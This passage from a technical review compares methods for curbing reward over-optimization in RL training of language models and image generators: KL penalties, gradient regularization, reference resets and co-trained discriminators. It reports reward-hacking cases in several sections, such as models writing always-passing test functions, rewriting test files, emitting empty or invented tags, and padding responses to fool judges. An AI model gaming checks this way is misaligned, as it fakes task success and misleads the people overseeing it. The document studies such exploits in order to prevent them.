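A KL penalty penalizes distance from the reference policy, but a reward model is reliable near its own training data, which is not necessarily near the reference policy. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data, and called a response *supported* if that model gave every token in it a nonzero probability. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 percent of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1 percent of those involving unsupported ones, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

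Dai and colleagues' method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and doesn't change the value of other tokens. It doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the reference within the supported region. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three proxy rewards of different sizes. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising at KL distances well beyond the point where it began to fall under a KL penalty.

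Like a style reward, BSPO uses a dataset as its reference instead of the model's earlier behavior. But it only excludes responses outside the data and doesn't train the policy to match how often each response occurs. Like the KL penalty, it doesn't protect against the reward model's errors on responses inside the reward model's own training data. The experiments also used a gold model in place of people, whose preferences are less consistent.

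### Why reasoning models often train without a penalty

Around 2025, developers began to drop the KL term when training models to reason through math and programming problems. The main argument, from the open-source training system *DAPO* (2025), is that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its initial policy, so there is no point in restraining it. *DAPO* also replaces the reward model, which a policy might exploit, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds that dropping the penalty removes the need to keep a second model in memory and run it on every response.

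Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the KL penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. The argument for removing it mainly concerns one of its three functions, limiting exploitation, and several groups that removed it had problems with the other two.

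One of these is **stabilizing updates**. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily without a KL term, and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. A penalty this weak puts almost no limit on where the policy ends up. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a standard training method also collapsed without a KL penalty when the reward came only at the end of an episode. That penalty compared the policy with the recent version that had generated the training data, not with a fixed reference, so it limited the size of each step but not the total distance the policy could move.

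The other is **preserving abilities**. In *APO* (2025), a model that answers questions about images learned faster without the KL penalty and was ahead for most of the training run. Then its reasoning scores began to fall, while the penalized model's kept rising. The penalized model also consistently scored higher on general benchmarks, which suggests that the unpenalized model was forgetting what it already knew. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) designs a KL term solely for this purpose. The term's main part compares the new and old policies only on correct responses, and removing it caused marked forgetting in mathematics.

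A value of β that suits one purpose can be wrong for another. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tried using a KL penalty to train a model whose half-finished solutions a weaker model could continue. At a β of 0.001, the model kept its ability, but its solutions became no easier for the weaker model to continue. At 0.1, its own performance fell by more than five percentage points.

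Models can exploit rule-based rewards, too. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model sometimes left its reasoning section empty and still collected the reward for correct formatting. When the researchers then rewarded longer responses, the model added extra empty tags.

### Exploitation with and without the penalty

Measurements from 2026 differ on how much the penalty helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the scores of a language-model judge, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Scores from a stronger judge indicated that all five policies exploited the training judge to a similar degree.

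In other experiments, the penalty helped. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate graphical interfaces. The training reward rose almost identically with and without the penalty, but evaluation performance fell noticeably without it. The KL coefficient for the larger agents was only 0.005. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned to pass programming tests by writing its own test function that always reported success. Without regularization, it did this in up to 49.8 percent of responses. A KL-based regularizer with a weight of 0.05 reduced that to almost zero and kept most of the accuracy gain.

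The formula for the optimum suggests an explanation. The programming model learned its trick only during training, so the trick was presumably rare under the reference, and a KL penalty strongly discourages behavior that is rare under the reference. It does little to discourage an exploit that needs only a small change to an ordinary response. This remains a hypothesis, because none of these experiments varied how common the exploit was under the reference while keeping everything else the same.

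*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses the reference model to calibrate the reward, which mitigated exploitation even without a KL term (β = 0).

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the penalty altogether. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a slight change to the response makes a large difference to its proxy reward. The true quality of a response rarely changes so abruptly, so a sharp peak is probably an error in the proxy. *Gradient regularization* therefore steers training toward flatter regions by maximizing

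J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength. Computing the gradient of ‖∇J‖² directly would be expensive, so each update approximates it.

1. Sample responses, score them and compute the gradient.
2. Move the parameters a very small distance along that gradient and compute a second gradient there, using the same responses.
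3. Restore the original parameters, and use the difference between the two gradients to correct the update.

The second gradient raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small addition to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

AMP's gradient penalty also favors flatness, but it acts on the discriminator, flattening its score around the reference data. Gradient regularization instead leaves the reward unchanged and moves the policy to regions where the reward is already flat.

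Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on general instructions, where a reward model supplied the reward, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The first three rows give the win rate against reference responses, and the others give accuracy on the test problems.

| Reward and model size (parameters) | No regularization | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
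| Reward model, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

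Gradient regularization did best in every row, but the table also has some of the strongest evidence for the KL penalty. When the larger model trained on a judge's scores without regularization, its accuracy fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. With a KL penalty, it rose to 55.5 percent instead. In the smaller model's runs, the unregularized policy exploited the judge by writing many brackets and invented formatting tags, the kind of strange text that a KL penalty should prevent. With a rule-based reward, there was less for the penalty to prevent, and it lowered the small model's accuracy by 8 points.

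The comparison on GSM8K may somewhat favor gradient regularization. The experimenters tried two learning rates for it and for unregularized training, but don't report doing so for the KL penalty, whose β they didn't tune for this task. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, while a language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens. Finally, if a reward model wrongly gives every long answer a high score, the reward is flat across those answers, so the method has no sharp peak to avoid and might even lead the policy toward them.

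### Moving the reference

The *reference resets* in the table keep the KL penalty but replace the reference policy with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used resets to keep very long training runs stable and the model's outputs varied.

If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After k stages the result is

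π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( k · r(x, y) / β )

This is the same policy that a single stage would produce with a penalty of β/k. Five stages at a β of 0.3 should therefore match one long stage at 0.06. When Ackermann and colleagues tried this on a summarization task, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. Lowering β step by step to imitate the resets also helped, but not as much. Two policies trained toward the same theoretical optimum can therefore earn similar proxy rewards but differ in how much they exploit the proxy.

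Their explanation is that long training within each stage leads the policy to flatter regions, where the proxy is more accurate, and the next stage starts from there. Resets raised the win rate on summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for one 1-billion-parameter model and also improved two of the other three models tested. On general instructions, however, the table shows no consistent advantage for resets over an ordinary KL penalty.

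A reference that moves too quickly gives little protection against reward exploitation. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) trained an image generator to include readable text, using an older version of the generator as the reference. When the reference followed the generator quickly, training converged faster, but the pictures degenerated into plain text on flat backgrounds.

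A co-trained discriminator also changes throughout training, but its reference data don't. In the earlier example of walking and running, the reference runs 10 percent of the time, running earns a bonus of 0.3, and β is 0.27. The first stage raises the share of running to 25 percent. If the reference policy is reset to the current policy after every stage, the share rises to 51, 76 and 90 percent over the next three stages. Under AMP with an ideal co-trained discriminator, it stays at 25 percent however long training continues, because the discriminator always compares the policy's current behavior with clips in which the actor runs 10 percent of the time.

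## What happens when a discriminator rewards a language model?

Like simulated characters, a language model can learn a lot from a discriminator that keeps training but exploits one that has stopped training. Most text systems use the discriminator as nearly the whole reward, so they test imitation rather than regularization. In the closest match to AMP, adding a discriminator to a flawed task reward cut cheating to 1 percent, while weak KL penalties left it above 96 percent.

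### From motion clips to written responses

Human writing, like motion clips, comes without probabilities, and so does text from a commercial model whose owner sells only its output. A KL penalty toward the source of such text requires both the source's probabilities and the trained policy's. The policy's are known exactly, but the source's are unavailable, so a discriminator has to estimate the ratio between the two from samples.

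*TextGAIL* (2020) applied Ho and Ermon's imitation method to text. It treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, and the discriminator gives each response one score. In this setup, matching actions is the same as matching occupancy measures, as it is with a KL penalty on single responses. Scoring each response only once also removes AMP's survival bonus, because extra steps don't earn extra reward, although a discriminator can still overrate long responses.

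Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove what such a discriminator learns. If it trains to score the reference author's response above the policy's response to the same prompt, its best possible score is

D(x, y) = log( p(y|x) / π(y|x) ) + c(x)

where p is the author's distribution and c depends only on the prompt. The constant has no effect under GRPO, the training method in all the recent systems below, because GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt. The rest is −log u, the log-odds style reward, so the policy minimizes KL(π ‖ p).

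A system could combine this with a task reward and an ordinary KL penalty:

E r(x, y) − w · KL(π ‖ p) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

By the same algebra as for a KL penalty alone, the optimum is

π* ∝ p^(w/(w+β)) · π_ref^(β/(w+β)) · exp( r / (w+β) )

The target is a blend of the author's distribution and the reference policy, reweighted by reward. The text systems below that keep a KL term set β to 0.001. If w is 1, the reference policy then has about 0.1 percent of the weight in the blend. Such a small term may steady the updates, but it barely changes where the policy should end up. (GRPO often rescales the rewards for each prompt, so the effective w varies.)

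### SPIN, where the policy is its own discriminator

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which has no separate discriminator. As *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a training toolkit, describes it, a frozen copy of the model answers every prompt in a set of human-written examples. The model then trains to prefer the human response y⁺ to the copy's response y⁻. With π_old for the copy, the loss is

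−log σ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ), where s(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) )

This is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for learning from pairs of better and worse responses, except that the human response always counts as better. The log-ratio s does the discriminator's job, since training raises it for human text and lowers it for the copy's text. Ma and colleagues' result applies to this loss too, so the best s is log(p/π_old) plus a constant for each prompt. Solving for the policy gives

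π ∝ π_old · ( p / π_old )^(1/β)

With β = 1, one perfect round of training would make the model's distribution match the human data. A larger β would move the model only part of the way, and a smaller β would overshoot. At β = 0.1, for example, a kind of response that people write twice as often as the model does has its probability multiplied by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, before normalization. Once the model matches the human data, the ratio of human to model probabilities is constant, so further rounds don't change the model.

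SPIN needs no reinforcement learning because the policy and the discriminator are the same network. After each round, the new model replaces the frozen copy. This resembles the reference resets used with KL penalties, but SPIN's target doesn't drift because the human responses stay the same.

In the original SPIN experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the first round did about as well as DPO with 62,000 new examples, and the second did better on most benchmarks. SPIN has no task reward, so its discriminator serves as the training objective rather than a regularizer.

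### Freezing the discriminator on text

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong et al., 2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from about 200,000 of its responses. The method, GAD, starts with an epoch of supervised fine-tuning on these responses, during which the discriminator also trains. The discriminator is a copy of the student model with an added output for the score. For two more epochs, the student trains on that score while the discriminator continues to learn. The only other term in the student's objective is a KL term with a weight of 0.001.

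For comparison, they trained a discriminator for two epochs against the student as it was after supervised copying, froze it, and used it to train that same student. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the frozen discriminator with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. Training with the co-trained discriminator ran for thousands of steps without such a collapse.

This fills a gap in the motion evidence, where Mu and colleagues tested a frozen discriminator only on new policies trained from scratch. Ye and colleagues' student started where the frozen discriminator should have been most accurate, and it still learned to exploit it. However, the comparison covers only one setup, and response length is the only evidence of exploitation.

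Response length also complicates the claim that the co-trained version showed no reward hacking. These are the results for the largest student on held-out chat prompts, where a score of 50 means GPT-4o rated the response equal to its own.

| Model | Score from GPT-4o | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 |
| Supervised copying | 50.6 | 319 |
| Co-trained discriminator | 52.1 | 439 |
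| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | 329 |

The student's responses became a third longer than the teacher's, an obvious difference that an ideal discriminator would have penalized. Ye and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report partly by whether its responses were an acceptable length. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a judge's bias toward long answers, although human raters also preferred GAD's responses to those of the other two student versions in most comparisons.

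Results depend on the balance between the student and the discriminator for text, as they do for motion. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the score for supervised copying. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

Ma and colleagues added a replay buffer to GAD, filling half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from roughly the last 16 updates. Average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points across two student models and three judges. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh responses fell below chance once with the buffer, compared with six times without it. In AMP, a buffer delays the penalty for new behavior, but some delay seems to help in GAD. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80 percent of the time and answer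 B otherwise, while the student currently gives A 20 percent of the time. A discriminator trained only on fresh responses scores A higher than B by 2.8. If recent versions of the student gave A and B equally often, mixing in their answers reduces the gap to 2.0, so the student is less likely to change too much in response to one batch.

### Replacing the task reward altogether

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a discriminator that reasons in writing before it decides. In its method, RARO, one language model serves as both the policy and the discriminator, or critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's and must either identify the expert's or declare a tie. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic picks the wrong answer and 0.6 for a tie. There is no task reward, and the KL weight is again 0.001.

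The table compares RARO with supervised copying, reinforcement learning with a real verifier, and three rounds of DPO with the expert's answer as the preferred response and the model's own as the rejected one. This DPO baseline is nearly the same as SPIN. The first two rows give accuracy, and the last gives the win rate against published poems, as judged by GPT-5.

| Task and model size (parameters) | Supervised copying | Repeated DPO, best round | RARO | With a verifier |
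|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

On the puzzles, repeated DPO got worse with each round, falling from 40.4 to 32.2 percent. It used a β of 0.1, so overshooting is one possible reason.

In the mathematics task, the expert data are only the correct final answers, so imitating the expert is the same as solving the problem, and the critic's score is an estimate of the task reward. Poetry has no separate measure of success, so the critic's score has to reflect both quality and style.

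RARO also shows how a policy can exploit a critic that is still learning. Without a replay buffer, the policy cycled through old tricks that the critic no longer detected. After about 300 steps the critic's reward swung wildly, and eventually it labeled every comparison a tie. The small mathematics model reached 35.4 percent accuracy without the buffer, compared with 41.3 percent for the full method. The buffer prevented this by drawing half of the critic's comparisons from all past answers. Rewards on poetry still oscillated, though they trended upward.

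### A discriminator beside a task reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, come closest to AMP. Their method, VARL, keeps a verifier and co-trains a discriminator on human or model-written examples. It multiplies the two signals instead of adding them:

r = (1 if the response passes the verifier, otherwise 0) · D

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the response came from the examples. The verifier defines success and the discriminator keeps the response close to the examples, so the discriminator is a regularizer in the sense used for AMP.

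In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent while keeping edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs. In story writing, a language-model judge supplied the task reward. When the model was trained on that reward alone, more than half its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of human stories. VARL stayed much closer to the human mix of tones and raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent, slightly less than training on the judge alone did.

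The third task directly tested whether a model would cheat. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return its solution with an unchanged test file, but it could pass by rewriting the tests. It first went through supervised training on examples, 10 percent of which cheated. After reinforcement learning with a KL weight of 0, 0.001 or 0.01, it cheated in over 96 percent of responses. With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell to 1 percent, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent.

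The strengths of the two terms are a simpler explanation for the difference than the one Damani and colleagues give, which is that a KL penalty works on tokens while their discriminator scores whole responses. The token penalties add up exactly to the divergence between whole responses. If the reference policy cheats 10 percent of the time, a policy that always cheats but otherwise writes like the reference has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. At a β of 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, compared with a task reward of 1. If cheating is ten times as common among the policy's passing responses as in the data, an ideal discriminator gives it a D of 1/11, so a cheating response gets a reward of only 0.09. An honest solution would get nearly 1, so even a policy that solves 20 percent of the puzzles would get a higher average reward by trying to solve them than by cheating.

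A stronger KL penalty might therefore have stopped the cheating, but perhaps also much of the learning. In a similar coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, raising the weight of an ordinary KL penalty suppressed cheating mostly by preventing learning, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. VARL's cheating rate of 1 percent is also lower than the theory of matching predicts, since a policy that matched the examples exactly would cheat 10 percent of the time. The same result may not appear on other tasks.

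Multiplying the task reward by D matters because the discriminator's penalty is capped. Damani and colleagues say that using D as the reward minimizes the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, Σ (p − q)² / (p + q), where q is the policy's distribution. That matches the reward's value but not its gradient, the same problem as in AMP's χ² claim. By the −f′(u) rule, a reward of D = 1/(1 + u) instead reduces KL(p ‖ m), where m is again the midpoint of p and q. That divergence can't exceed log 2 (0.69), so if the two rewards are added, a large enough task reward can outweigh it, as in AMP. If they are multiplied, a cheating response gets almost no reward once D is near zero, however large the task reward. Adding them instead made little difference in bug fixing but did much worse on the puzzles. The drawback of multiplying is that a correct solution unlike anything in the examples also receives almost no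 reward.

The discriminator's inputs mattered as much as they do for motion. When given raw stories, the discriminator relied heavily on their length, and the policy's response length swung up and down. Damani and colleagues instead gave it short summaries of plot, style and tone, which made training steadier.

Only the story experiments combine a task reward, a discriminator and a KL penalty, which was included because training was unstable without it. Increasing the KL weight to 0.01 without a discriminator brought the stories closer to human ones, but not as close as VARL did. No experiment varies the weights of both the discriminator and the KL penalty to show what each adds to the other.

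### Adversarial rewards for images

Image generators exploit learned rewards in visible ways. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists artifacts and oversaturated colors that appear while the reward is still rising. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) address this by turning the reward model into a discriminator. They start from PickScore, a model of human preferences between images. Whenever the generator's images score higher on average than a set of reference images, they retrain the reward model to tell the two sets apart.

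The original generator had a PickScore of 21.70. Ordinary training raised it to 22.82 and the adversarial method raised it to 22.78, but training with a KL penalty raised it to only 21.84. The penalty prevented nearly all of the gain, though a weaker one might have allowed more, and Mao and colleagues say its strength is hard to set. Human raters preferred the adversarial method's image quality to that of ordinary training in 70 percent of comparisons.

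This differs slightly from AMP because one network supplies both the task reward and the comparison with the data. For rewards based on legible text, they add a fixed measure of similarity to reference images, which is a style term without a discriminator. They also tried a discriminator as the only reward, training a small classifier on top of a frozen vision model. Raters preferred the look of the resulting images to that of the original generator's images in 72 percent of comparisons, but the discriminator was again the objective being optimized.

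### Retraining a discriminator or asking people again

Reward models for mathematics also benefit from updates during training. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained on a fixed reward model collapsed around step 120. Its reward jumped to nearly 1 while its accuracy fell from 58 percent to below 52 percent. When the reward model was updated along with the policy, rewards stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05 percent.

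Christiano and colleagues collected new human comparisons. Retraining a discriminator is cheaper, but its labels carry less information because they record who wrote a response, not whether it is good. If a policy produces an excellent kind of answer that the data don't contain, an ideal discriminator scores it as low as gibberish, whereas a person could tell them apart.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that labeling all expert text as positive and all policy text as negative trains a critic to recognize style instead of sound reasoning. Its method labels the policy's reasoning as positive when it reaches the expert's answer, and adds expert reasoning with deliberately inserted errors to the negatives. The labels then track quality better without new human judgment, but only where matching the expert's final answer is a good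 sign of quality.

Mao and colleagues' rule for retraining has the same weakness. It counts any average score above that of the reference images as a sign of exploitation, so a generator that really surpassed those images would trigger it too. This could realistically happen because the reference images came from another image generator, Qwen-Image. New human comparisons could distinguish real improvement from exploitation, but a policy can also learn to exploit people's biases, and each round takes time and money. None of these experiments includes a run with new human preferences, so they can't show how much those would help.
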